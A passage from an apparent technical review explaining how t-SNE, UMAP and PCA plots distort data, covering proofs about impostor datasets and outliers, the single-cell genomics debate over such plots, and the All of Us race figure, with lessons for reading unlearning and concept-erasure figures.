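A PCA start can misplace small groups of points, which matters for unlearning because the forget set may be a small share of the data plotted. Kobak and Berens plotted mouse retina cells in which a few rare types differed sharply from the rest, yet these types ended up in the middle of the plot instead of at its edge. They had too few cells to influence the first two principal components, and the high perplexity made them attract unrelated clusters. A small forgotten class could likewise end up in the middle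 of a plot without having become similar to anything there.

### Axes, cluster sizes and gaps

The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no units because both methods use only the distances between plotted points. Rotating or flipping the plot leaves those distances unchanged, so every orientation is equally good. Kobak and Berens rotated one of their plots by 90 degrees and flipped it because it looked better. Stretching a plot in one direction does change the distances, so its proportions should stay the same in journals and slides. In a PCA plot, a step to the right always corresponds to the same change in the activation.

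Cluster sizes have no fixed unit because each point has its own width. A tight group and a loose one can have the same neighbour probabilities and so take up similar areas. In UMAP, min_dist also affects how tightly points pack. Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring, using the ring itself as the starting layout. Although the data already had two dimensions, UMAP squeezed the band almost to a line.

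The gaps between clusters depend on the balance between attraction and repulsion, which varies with the method, its settings and the number of points. UMAP has stronger attraction relative to repulsion than t-SNE, so its clusters are more compact and have more white space between them. t-SNE produces similar plots if exaggeration stays on, at a factor of about 4, until the end of the run. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) calculates that UMAP's sampling leaves only about m log(k)/n of the repulsion in its published loss, where m is the number of random points sampled per pull, k is the number of nearest neighbors and n is the number of points. Doubling the number of points halves that fraction. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) confirms the effect on size by matching the overall size of ordinary UMAP plots with a version of UMAP without sampling,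 adjusting only the strength of repulsion. A wider gap in the second panel of a before-and-after figure may therefore reflect a different number of points rather than a change in the model.

### Choosing a method

PCA is the natural choice for seeing the overall variance. Kobak and Berens compared it with t-SNE on artificial 50-dimensional data containing 15 groups within three larger classes. The PCA plot showed the three classes clearly, and its distances had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those in the full space, against 0.51 for t-SNE with default settings. But it showed no structure within the classes. On average, almost none of a point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space were among its ten nearest in the plot.

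t-SNE and UMAP are better for seeing neighbourhoods. On the same data, t-SNE showed all 15 groups, though five of them partly overlapped, as they did in the full space. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* compared six methods on four real datasets, and t-SNE preserved local structure best. It can even make neighbours more informative about class. When van der Maaten and Hinton classified handwritten digits by their single nearest neighbour, the error rate was 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two coordinates from a version of t-SNE.

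This applies to groups more than to individual points. In Kobak and Berens's test, t-SNE kept only 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours. Such a plot can show that an image lies among the frogs, but not that the frog plotted beside it is the most similar one.

PCA is also the simplest method for adding new points to an existing plot. The researcher subtracts the old average from each new activation vector and projects the result onto the old v₁ and v₂, which gives exact coordinates without moving any other point. The plot will not show any new variation at right angles to the old axes.

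Standard t-SNE has no formula that turns an activation into a position. To place a new point, Kobak and Berens find its ten nearest neighbours among the original points and put it at the median of their plotted positions. When they removed 100 cells one at a time and put them back this way, most landed within their own clusters. Parametric t-SNE and parametric UMAP instead train a neural network to compute the coordinates. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes parametric UMAP among other extensions.

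The median method assumes that the original data include points similar to the new one. If they don't, it still places the new point among the old ones. An edited model's activations, added this way to a plot of the original model's, will therefore appear inside the old map, perhaps in the middle of a cluster, even if the edit has moved them far from anything the original model produced.

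## What t-SNE and UMAP are known to distort

If the activations form round, well-separated groups, t-SNE will very probably show them as clusters, which has been proven under stated conditions. But clear clusters can also appear when the groups are barely separated, and the plot can fail to show groups in data that don't meet those conditions.

### What the guarantees cover

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, t-SNE's opening phase. They proved that the plotted points of each true cluster contract exponentially fast towards a small ball. They argued, but did not prove, that a random start makes different clusters extremely unlikely to end up in the same place.

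Arora and colleagues proved that t-SNE separates clusters, with high probability, if the data meet two conditions. Within a cluster, most squared distances between points must be close to a single value, and no two points can be much closer than that. Between clusters, every squared distance must exceed this value by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. In the resulting layout, two points from the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside the cluster.

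The theorem requires only modest separation between clusters. In 4,096 dimensions, a normally distributed cluster has a radius of about 64, but under the fourth-root rule the centers of two clusters need to be only about 8 apart, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. So even where the theorem applies, white space between two clusters in the plot doesn't mean there is a wide gap between them in the data.

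The proofs also differ from ordinary use. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, point out that the proofs generally assume an exaggeration factor proportional to the number of points, whereas programs use 12. Linderman and Steinerberger's contraction result does extend to the standard settings, for up to about 20,000 points. The proofs describe the layout at the end of early exaggeration, and in Li and Mossel's experiments the finished plot looked significantly different.

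Real data may not meet the conditions. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues, who found real datasets with clusters that t-SNE failed to show. Changing the perplexity or the optimisation method didn't help, and a lower loss sometimes came with a worse plot.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

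If every squared distance between data points grows by the same amount C, t-SNE's neighbour probabilities don't change. Lee and Verleysen (2011) described this property in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*. Several of the results in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025), which examines what a t-SNE plot reveals about the data behind it, depend on this property.

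The proof is short. To compute the probability p(j|i), t-SNE divides exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) by the sum of such terms over all the other points. Adding C to the squared distance gives

exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−C/2σᵢ²) · exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²).

The factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) is the same for every j, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. Each width σᵢ therefore gives the same probabilities and perplexity as before, and the program selects the same widths. Any given layout then has the same loss for both datasets, so two runs from the same starting layout produce the same plot.

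Points with the new distances always exist. We can construct them by giving each original point its own extra dimension, in which its coordinate is √(C/2) and every other point's is zero. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) in two of the new dimensions, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

The silhouette score shows how much separation can disappear in this way. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the score for the dataset is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that the groups are hardly separated. Suppose that points are 1 apart within each of two groups and 2 apart between them, and that we add 96 to every squared distance:

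| | Original data | After adding 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 97 |
| Squared distance between groups | 4 | 100 |
| Distance within a group | 1 | 9.85 |
| Distance between groups | 2 | 10 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |

The t-SNE plot is the same for both columns. PCA would also show two groups in both cases, but unlike t-SNE, it gives the share of variance each axis explains, which would reveal the difference. With 500 points in each group, the first axis explains 60% of the variance in the original data and 1.6% after the change.

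### Impostor datasets

Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove a general theorem. For any dataset with labelled groups and any chosen fraction, such as a hundredth, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's. t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both datasets at every perplexity, where a possible output is any layout at which the gradient of the loss is zero. A plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero.

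To build an impostor, they compute the squared distance between every pair of points and scale these values down so that the largest equals a small number ε. They then add 1 to each and calculate a set of points with the resulting squared distances. If ε is 0.01, every squared distance lies between 1 and 1.01, so no two distances differ by more than about 0.5%.

One demonstration compared PBMC3k, a standard collection of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers, with an impostor dataset. The t-SNE plots of the two were hard to tell apart, but a chart of all the pairwise distances showed far weaker groups in the impostor.

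The impostor dataset preserves the order of the distances, so every cell keeps the same nearest neighbours. A classifier that labels each cell by its nearest neighbours would do equally well on both datasets. The plot therefore groups the cells correctly, and separation in it is still evidence that the data carry the label. The only mistake would be to read the white space as a measure of how far apart the groups are.

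After the shift, n points occupy n − 1 dimensions, so a set of activations with 4,096 numbers each can form an exact impostor only if it contains at most 4,097 activations. Running PCA before t-SNE also makes the match approximate, because PCA discards part of the shift. But approximate impostors can still mislead. Using 1,000 points from two normal distributions in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues ran PCA and still obtained similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores.

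### Different plots from nearly identical data

Because shrinking and shifting leave the plot unchanged, any t-SNE plot can come from data in which all distances are almost equal. Any two such datasets are almost the same, yet their plots may have nothing in common. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this by making several altered versions of a set of 200 equidistant points. The versions' squared distances differed from each other by no more than about 1%, but their plots differed strikingly.

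High-dimensional data tend towards this condition. Lee and Verleysen note that if the d coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distances is √(2/d) times their average. This ratio falls from 100% in two dimensions to 4.5% in 1,000. A small percentage change in distances may therefore matter to t-SNE. But Bergam and colleagues chose their alterations to produce particular plots, so their experiment doesn't show that random changes of 1% would have such large effects.

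When data points are nearly equidistant, even the layout with the lowest loss can be misleading. Li and Mossel prove that if more than three points are all equally far apart, the two-dimensional layout with the lowest loss puts them all on the same spot. They also prove that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant, the best layout puts almost all of them inside a tiny ball, assuming the same fixed width for every point. Running the program longer to lower the loss may therefore make the plot less informative.

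### Structure in data that have none

The plots can also contain patterns that aren't in the data. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes a test of UMAP on points from a single normal distribution in three dimensions, which has no clusters. The plot still had denser and sparser patches. After the researchers aligned 1,000 runs, the median position of each point was almost the same as in a single run.

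Researchers often repeat a plot with several random seeds to check whether a pattern is real. That check would have failed here because UMAP responded to the same chance irregularities in the sample every time. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run reduced the problem. The stability of UMAP plots varied widely across 31 datasets. A pattern that changes between runs is suspect, but it could be false even if it stays the same.

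Haridas and Murray offer a partial explanation for t-SNE. For data that look the same from every direction around their centre, they construct infinitely many layouts where the gradient is zero, some with separate clumps. Their main theorem depends on two unproved conjectures. A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee that the program would stop at such a layout, since small disturbances might move it away.

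### How one point can hide two clusters

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one point at the average of the 400. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the groups are not too far apart, the squared distance between two points is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each point to the average is only about 2,000, so the added point is by far the nearest neighbour of every other point. At a perplexity of 30, it receives about 55% of each point's neighbour probability, if we treat the other 399 points as equally distant. The program also has to use larger widths to reach that perplexity, which blurs the small differences in distance that distinguished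 the two groups.

Lower perplexities make this worse. At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE assigns all of each point's probability to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding one point can make data with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from data with no groups.

They tried a similar attack on 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They added 220 points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles. This roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot, although the articles' vectors had not changed.

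An edit to a model could create such a point by accident. If the edit replaced one plotted input's activation with the average of the others, two classes might merge in the second panel even though no other activation had moved.

### How far out an outlier can appear

t-SNE plots also understate how unusual a point is. Bergam and colleagues measure this by the widest empty strip that separates one point from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if their diameter is smaller than that). In the full space, this ratio can be as large as one likes. In a finished t-SNE plot, it can't exceed about 3.27 when there are many points, whatever the data.

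The limit exists because each point's neighbour probabilities add up to at least 1/(2n), so the other points attract even a remote one. As the remote point moves away from the others in the plot, the repulsion between them weakens. Beyond a certain distance, the attraction is always stronger and the program moves the point back.

In practice, the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2 in their t-SNE plots. One test used financial data in which 50 of 5,050 records were fraudulent. All 50 were outliers in the original 30 dimensions. PCA kept most of them apart from the ordinary records, but t-SNE mixed them in. Bergam and colleagues also added 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles, about one for every two articles, and the topic clusters in the t-SNE plot were as clear as before.

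The fraud result doesn't depend on artificial points, so it is the most direct warning for ordinary use. If an edit moved a few activations far from everything the original model produced, PCA would probably show them well apart from the others, but t-SNE might place them at the edge of an existing cluster.

### What carries over to UMAP

UMAP shares these problems to differing degrees. It subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour before computing weights, so adding a constant to all the distances leaves the weights unchanged, but adding a constant to the squared distances changes them. For example, if we add 96 to the squared distances, neighbours at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 move to 9.85, 9.91 and 10, and the middle one goes from 50% to 42% of the way between the other two.

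The change has little effect on the plot because, as Damrich and Hamprecht showed, UMAP mostly reproduces which points are neighbours and discards how near they are. Adding a constant to the squared distances doesn't change anyone's neighbours. Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on several of their test cases, with these results:

| Change to the data | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant added to every squared distance | Same plot from the same start | Similar plot, but clusters may move |
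| Small alterations to nearly equal distances | Very different plots | Very different plots |
| One point added at the average | Two clusters can disappear | Weaker effect, though several points can reshape the clusters |
| Distant outliers added | Outliers often at the edges of clusters | Outliers often inside clusters |

These UMAP results are experimental. Bergam and colleagues call them preliminary, and their theorems cover only t-SNE.

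### A limit on every two-dimensional map

Any method will cause some distortion. In the example with 400 points and one at their average, the added point is closer to each of the 400 than any two of them are to each other. In a plane, a point can have at most five neighbours arranged like this. With six, two of them would be at most 60 degrees apart as seen from the point, so they would be at least as close to each other as the farther one is to the point.

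Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) generalise this argument in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They represent the data as a graph that links neighbouring points, and ask how many dimensions it takes to place every linked pair closer together than some cut-off and every unlinked pair at least that far apart. For nearly all graphs with n points, this takes at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions in ordinary Euclidean space, or about 66 for 1,000 points.

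That figure overstates the problem for activations. It counts all graphs equally, and in a typical graph each point has links to about half the others. If each of n points has the same small number of links, k, then a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough. Two dimensions still become too few for most such graphs as n grows, but the proved minimum rises slowly. For 10,000 points with 16 neighbours each, it is only about 1.6 dimensions, which doesn't rule out an accurate two-dimensional map. Experiments give stronger evidence of distortion at that size. In Kobak and Berens's test, for example, t-SNE kept a small share of nearest neighbours.

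According to Snoeck and colleagues, the barrier remains even when clusters are clear, because it concerns individual neighbours. Their result is therefore compatible with Arora and colleagues' guarantee.

### Why insensitivity to a shift can help

Lee and Verleysen regard the same property as a main reason t-SNE works so well. Squared distances in a high-dimensional space cluster around a large average, while those in a plane vary from almost zero upwards, so no layout in a plane can match the original distances directly. t-SNE can match the differences between the squared distances instead, because its probabilities don't depend on their constant part.

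This also filters out some noise. Suppose the two groups from the silhouette example lie in 4,096 dimensions, and we add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 to each coordinate. The noise adds about 96 to every squared distance, varying by about 2 from pair to pair. The silhouette score falls to about 0.015, as in the table. But along the line between their averages, the groups are still about 16 standard deviations of the noise apart, so a linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly. t-SNE would probably still show two clusters.

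That plot correctly shows whether the activations still carry the label, but it exaggerates how large the difference between groups is compared with the spread inside them. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggeration can help with noisy data. Their plots of two normal distributions looked much the same for data in 250 dimensions as in 4,000, even though the distances between points were far more nearly equal in 4,000.

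Much of the evidence against t-SNE also comes from inputs that researchers constructed to make it fail. The impostors, the altered equidistant points and the points added at the average show how t-SNE can fail, but not how often it does so with activations. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, written by 21 researchers in the field, accepts that distortion is inevitable and defends the plots as a source of hypotheses that need separate tests.

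### Reading two panels from a changed model

Papers on unlearning often point to the retained classes as well as the forgotten one. The retained classes can form the same neat clusters in both panels even if the edit changed their representation, so a caption that says the edit preserved it may be wrong. For example, if the two columns of the silhouette table were the activations before and after an edit, the panels would be identical, although the separation between classes would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.015.

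If a class the model was edited to forget still forms a distinct cluster in the plot, that is evidence that the activations still distinguish it. But the edit may have moved it much closer to the other classes relative to their spread. Only distances computed from the activations themselves can show whether that happened.

If the forgotten class mixes with the others in the second panel, the cause may be a few activations that are each the nearest neighbour of many others. A researcher can count how often each activation is the nearest neighbour of another in the full space, remove any that are the nearest neighbour of hundreds, and run t-SNE again. The class may then separate from the others.

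## The dispute over these plots in single-cell genomics

Biologists who study single cells have argued since 2021 about how badly t-SNE and UMAP mislead on real measurements. Some of their experiments come close to testing whether we can conclude that a class is gone from a model because its points now mix with the others.

### Why biologists plot cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing estimates how active each gene is in each cell by counting the gene's RNA copies. It produces a table with one row per cell and one column per gene, much like a table of activations with one row per input. Cells of the same type tend to have similar rows. Biologists use the table to find cell types, see which types a disease or treatment changes, and work out how one type develops into another.

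In a typical analysis, researchers keep the 2,000 or so genes whose activity varies most, take logarithms of the counts, reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA and then run t-SNE or UMAP. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, shows a UMAP plot of four million mouse brain cells and suggests that UMAP is popular partly because such plots look striking.

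Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that biologists should stop relying on these plots. They divide the uses into four kinds and ask what a plot would have to preserve for each to be sound:

| Use | Typical conclusion | What the plot must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether datasets have merged | Cells from two laboratories now mix | Each cell's neighbours, and relations between groups |
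| Checking clusters | These cells are a distinct type, similar to that one | Relations between groups, and distances if the conclusion is about how far apart they are |
| Comparing densities | A treatment enlarged this population | Distances |
| Tracing development | These cells turn into those | Each cell's neighbours, and distances if arrows show the rate of change |

A caption's claim that a forgotten class now mixes with the others belongs in the first row, and a claim that the retained classes kept their structure belongs in the second.

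### How much the plots distorted real cells

Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene space with its 30 nearest in the plot. They used Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of all listed cells that appear on both lists. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. For t-SNE and UMAP, the average was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of about 0.7, the lists still share nearly half their cells (14 of 30, with 46 different cells across the two lists).

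t-SNE and UMAP were not responsible for all of this. The PCA step before them, which still left 50 dimensions, also lost many neighbours, particularly in the larger datasets. Cooley, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported poor preservation of neighbours by PCA as well as by the nonlinear methods. But t-SNE and UMAP added losses of their own. Between the PCA output and the final plot, the Jaccard distance averaged more than 0.8, which corresponds to sharing fewer than about 10 neighbours out of 30.

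To test how well the plots preserve relations between groups, Chari and Pachter took each cell type and ranked the other types by their average distance from it, both in the plot and in the full space. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. The correlations were 0.4 or lower, and some rankings were reversed. At a correlation of 0.4, 70% of the pairs of types keep their order, compared with 50% by chance.

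To test how well the plots preserve distances, Chari and Pachter searched data from mouse embryo cells for groups in which every cell was about equally far from every other. They found more than 2.5 million such groups, with three to eight cells each. In some groups all the distances were small, and in others all were large, but the UMAP plot spread both kinds out in the same way, so a reader could not have told them apart. In this dataset and one of mouse neurons, the ratio of the largest distance in a group to the smallest grew 4- to 200-fold in the plots. It grew by similar amounts among cells and their ten nearest neighbours.

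Some of this growth is unavoidable. Chari and Pachter prove that among n points in a plane, the largest distance is at least √((n − 2)/2) times the smallest, which is 1.7 for eight points and 71 for 10,000. Eight points can be arranged so that this ratio is only 2.2, with seven at the corners of a regular heptagon and one in the middle, so the groups alone don't explain increases of 4 to 200 times. The rest comes from the methods and from having to fit thousands of other cells into the same plane.

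### The figure of 1,842 dimensions

Chari and Pachter also write that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% "would require at least 1,842 dimensions". They base this on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about linear projections. The number comes from the formula

8 ln(n)/ε² = 8 × 9.21/0.2² = 1,842,

where n is the number of points and ε is the permitted error.

By the lemma, this many dimensions are enough for any 10,000 points, but a particular dataset may need fewer. If the 10,000 cells lay on a flat plane within the gene space, two dimensions would preserve all their distances exactly. Mathematicians have proved that in the worst case, the number of dimensions needed also grows with ln(n)/ε². In Chari and Pachter's own measurements, PCA with a few dozen dimensions largely preserved the ratios of largest to smallest distance, which suggests that cells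 need far fewer dimensions than the lemma provides.

Measurements of neighbours and distances show that two dimensions are still too few for most data of this kind. But 1,842 dimensions is not an established minimum for cells, or for 10,000 activations.

### When colours mix in the plot but not in the data

The laboratory and sequencing machine affect the counts, so cells of the same type may look different if they come from different sources, or batches. Integration methods adjust the data to remove these differences. Biologists then plot the cells, colour them by batch and take mixed colours as a sign that the method worked. Figures for concept erasure have the same form, but their colours show gender instead of batch.

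Chari and Pachter checked such plots by computing what share of each cell's 30 nearest neighbours had the same label as the cell, first in the full gene space and then in the plot. A share of 1 means no mixing. If mixing is complete, the share equals the fraction of all cells with that label. In one dataset of human pancreas cells, 1,276 were measured with a technique called CEL-Seq and 2,989 with another called SMART-Seq2, so if mixing were complete, about 30% of a CEL-Seq cell's neighbours would also be CEL-Seq cells.

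They made three comparisons. One used 56,528 cells from mouse embryos, and the label recorded whether each cell's embryo had grown in the womb or in laboratory culture. The other two used pancreas cells, merged using two integration methods, MNN and Scanorama.

| Data | Mixing in the full gene space | Mixing in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo cells after integration | Good | Worse |
| The same cells, rescaled after integration | None in some populations | Good |
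| Pancreas cells merged by MNN | Similar to Scanorama | Good |
| Pancreas cells merged by Scanorama | Similar to MNN | Poor |
| Other pancreas cells, before integration | Similar to after | Worse than in the full space |
| The same cells, after integration largely failed | Similar to before | Better than in the full space |

The rescaled embryo cells show that two colours can mix in a plot even when the groups they mark still differ in the full space. In the full space, some populations had no neighbours from the other group of embryos, so a vote among a cell's neighbours would have identified its origin every time. In the UMAP plot, those populations had disappeared and the two colours mixed well, so a reader would have concluded that the difference was gone.

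The comparison of MNN with Scanorama matters for papers that rank unlearning methods by their plots, because the two integration methods mixed the batches about equally well but MNN looked much better in UMAP. Chari and Pachter found similar distortions with t-SNE and with a different distance measure for finding neighbours. The PCA step sometimes caused the reversal, but leaving it out did not solve the problem.

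In the last pair of rows, integration left the cells about as unmixed as before, but the plots exaggerated the slight change because the projection reduced mixing in the "before" data and increased it in the "after" data. If the same happened with a model's activations, a standard two-panel figure would appear to show successful erasure after an edit that had done almost nothing.

These experiments cover only a few datasets, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often. They also show that results in the full space can depend on how researchers scale the data. The two versions of the embryo data contain the same cells and differ only in scaling, yet one was well mixed and the other partly unmixed. A researcher who looks for neighbours among activations must also choose whether to rescale each dimension first, and should report that choice.

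### Noise that took on the shape of a brain

Biologists also add new cells to an existing UMAP plot, using positions that the program learned from the old cells. To test this, Chari and Pachter plotted 6,963 cells from the mouse motor cortex, after reducing the data to 15 dimensions. They generated 5,000 uniformly random points in 15 dimensions, which had no clusters, and added them to the plot. The random points took on a structure like that of the brain cells.

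Adding an edited model's activations to an old t-SNE plot carries the same risk, because they might fall into the old clusters even if the edit destroyed the structure those clusters represent.

Changing a single setting could also alter a biological conclusion. Switching UMAP's n_neighbors between 5 and 50 made some populations of cells seem to exist in one group of embryos but not in the other. Chari and Pachter link such instability to published errors about which cells develop into which. Their example is a claim that antibody-producing cells turn into a different kind of white blood cell in severe COVID-19. A later study found no evidence of this.

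### The elephant

The best-known part of the paper is a plot in the shape of an elephant. Chari and Pachter built a neural network, Picasso, that can arrange cells in any shape. It compresses each cell's gene values to two numbers, which become the cell's position, and tries to reconstruct the gene values from them. Training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

- the reconstruction error, which is large if the two numbers retain little about the cell
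- the shape error, which is the total distance between the cells and the points of the elephant, after the program has matched each cell with a point of its own in the way that makes this total smallest

Chari and Pachter compared the elephant with standard plots of three datasets, using two scores. The first was the correlation between the distances separating cell types in the plot and those in the full space. The second was the same correlation for how spread out each type was. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the first score and better on the second. Chari and Pachter concluded that the elephant and the standard plots were "quantitatively similar in terms of fidelity", so the shapes in a standard plot were arbitrary as well.

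### The reply

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, answered only this argument. Two of them, Kobak and Berens, had written the guide to t-SNE whose tests appear in earlier sections. They reproduced both scores but objected that both measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. A plain PCA plot had scored best of all. They then computed four more scores for the same plots:

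| Score | What it measures | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN accuracy | How often a cell's ten plotted neighbours indicate its type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| kNN recall | Share of a cell's ten true neighbours that the plot keeps | 15% to 40% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score | How compact and separate the types are in the plot | Higher by more than 0.3 | Lower |
| Adjusted mutual information | How well clusters found in the plot match the types | Higher by more than 0.25 | Lower |

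A plot can have high accuracy and low recall at the same time. Suppose a cell type has 500 members and the plot shuffles them at random within their cluster. All ten of a cell's plotted neighbours will be the right type, so accuracy is 100%. But each plotted neighbour has only a 10 in 499 chance of being one of the cell's ten true neighbours, so recall is about 2%.

The four new scores refute the claim that the elephant-shaped plot is as good as t-SNE. Its cell types overlap so much that it is worse than t-SNE for anyone who wants to see cell types, regardless of its distance correlations.

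The low scores for PCA matter just as much to readers of before-and-after figures, because a PCA plot can mix the colours of classes that are present in the data. Lause and colleagues worried that the cell types in these datasets came from clustering, which might favour some methods, so they also simulated cells with known classes. t-SNE and UMAP separated those classes, but the PCA plot did not.

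Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the full gene space. They count this in the plots' favour because, they argue, distances in so many dimensions are unreliable. But a high score in the plot doesn't show that the groups are far apart in the data, as Bergam and colleagues proved with their impostor datasets.

The two papers also report different results for predicting a cell's label from its nearest neighbours. Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours, and their predictions were consistently worse in the plot than in higher-dimensional versions of the data, even with a form of UMAP that uses labels. Lause and colleagues used ten, and their predictions were at least as good in the plot as in the full gene space. The two groups also used different datasets, so both results may be correct. In one of Chari and Pachter's datasets, the label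 was the combination of drugs each cell had received, which the researchers knew from barcodes rather than clustering. Labels of this kind are closer to those on a forget set.

Herring and Lister (2025) go further than Lause and colleagues. In a conference poster, *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, they argue that keeping the same nearest neighbours is a poor test of whether a plot preserves structure. On their own graph-based measure, t-SNE and UMAP did well and arbitrary shapes did badly.

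### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that two-dimensional plots distort distances and advise against using the plotted coordinates in further calculations. Lause and colleagues add that anything a plot suggests needs to be confirmed in the high-dimensional data. Chari and Pachter concede that the plots can show the "broader strokes" of a dataset.

Lause and colleagues recommend the plots for exploring data, which includes checking its quality and forming hypotheses, such as whether two clusters are separate. Chari and Pachter call the plots "counter-productive" even for that. They argue that a reader can't tell which features of a plot are real without already knowing the answer, so people adjust the settings until the picture matches what they expected. They would rather measure mixing or similarity directly, then draw a diagram of the result if needed.

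Later researchers have tried to mark the doubtful points instead. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Jung and colleagues flag points whose positions change when the data change slightly, and Liu and colleagues score points for local and global distortion. These tools might meet part of Chari and Pachter's objection, but they had already criticised earlier attempts to show errors on the plots because nobody had defined which features a plot was supposed to show.

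Lause and colleagues say that they do not discuss the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper. Their reply therefore does not address the mixing experiments, which are the part of the paper most directly relevant to unlearning and erasure.

### The All of Us figure

The argument reached a wider public in February 2024, when *Nature* published *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program*. All of Us is a US programme that collects health data and DNA from volunteers. The paper described 245,388 genomes and included two UMAP plots in which each point was a person. The points were coloured by self-described race in one plot and by ethnicity in the other, and the colours formed distinct clusters.

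Geneticists objected that readers would take the islands for natural divisions between races. In *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024), Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory warned that many people would see the figure as support for the view that race and genetics align closely. Alexander Bick, one of the paper's authors, conceded that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis. Pachter also criticised the figure in a blog post, quoted in Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), and connected it to his work on cells.

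Irizarry showed how UMAP could produce such islands. He took public genetic data on African Americans and Puerto Ricans, many of whom have both European and West African ancestors, and added British, Spanish and Nigerian samples for comparison. UMAP split the two American groups into separate clusters, with a few people from each in the other's cluster. In a PCA plot of the same data, the two groups lay between the Europeans and the Nigerians with no clear gap.

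*Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* (Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues, 2025) explains why PCA suits this question. When populations mix, the frequency of each gene variant in their descendants is a weighted average of its frequencies in the original populations. People with mixed ancestry therefore lie along straight lines between those populations, and PCA, as a linear projection, keeps those lines straight.

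Gouveia and colleagues reanalysed 230,016 of the All of Us genomes and found gradients that cut across racial and ethnic categories, with 93.4% of the genetic variance lying within the categories. That figure alone does not rule out distinct groups, because two classes can be easy to tell apart even when the difference between them accounts for less than 1% of the variance, as in the worked example with 1,000 dimensions. Their estimates of individual ancestry are better evidence of gradients. Among Hispanic or Latino participants, Native American ancestry averaged 31% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

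The colours in the All of Us figure were informative, because self-described race is statistically related to ancestry. A label-shuffling test on the plot would have confirmed that. The mistake was reading the white space as a boundary. Similarly, a plot with one island per class shows that a model's activations differ by class. It doesn't show that the model has sharply separate categories, because inputs that lie between two classes in the full activation space may be plotted inside one of the two islands.

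### Plots as confirmation in other fields

Researchers outside genomics also commonly use plots to settle questions rather than raise them. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Most often, researchers already knew the groups, plotted the data and took visible separation as proof that their measurements could distinguish those groups. In the text of 65% of the papers, researchers compared clusters with each other. Many read meaning into the distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve those distances, and papers often omitted the settings used.

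Two of its examples illustrate the difference between separation and mixing. In one, physicists measured honey with an electronic sensor, and in a PCA plot the samples clustered by the flower they came from. That is reasonable evidence that the sensor detects the flower, as long as the researchers didn't try many plots and choose the best. In the other, chemists analysed turmeric and two related species. PCA did not clearly separate the three, but a method that used the species labels and seven components did. If the chemists had stopped at PCA, they might have concluded that their measurements contained no information about species. With only 42 samples, though, a method that uses the labels can find separation by chance, so the result needs checking on new samples.

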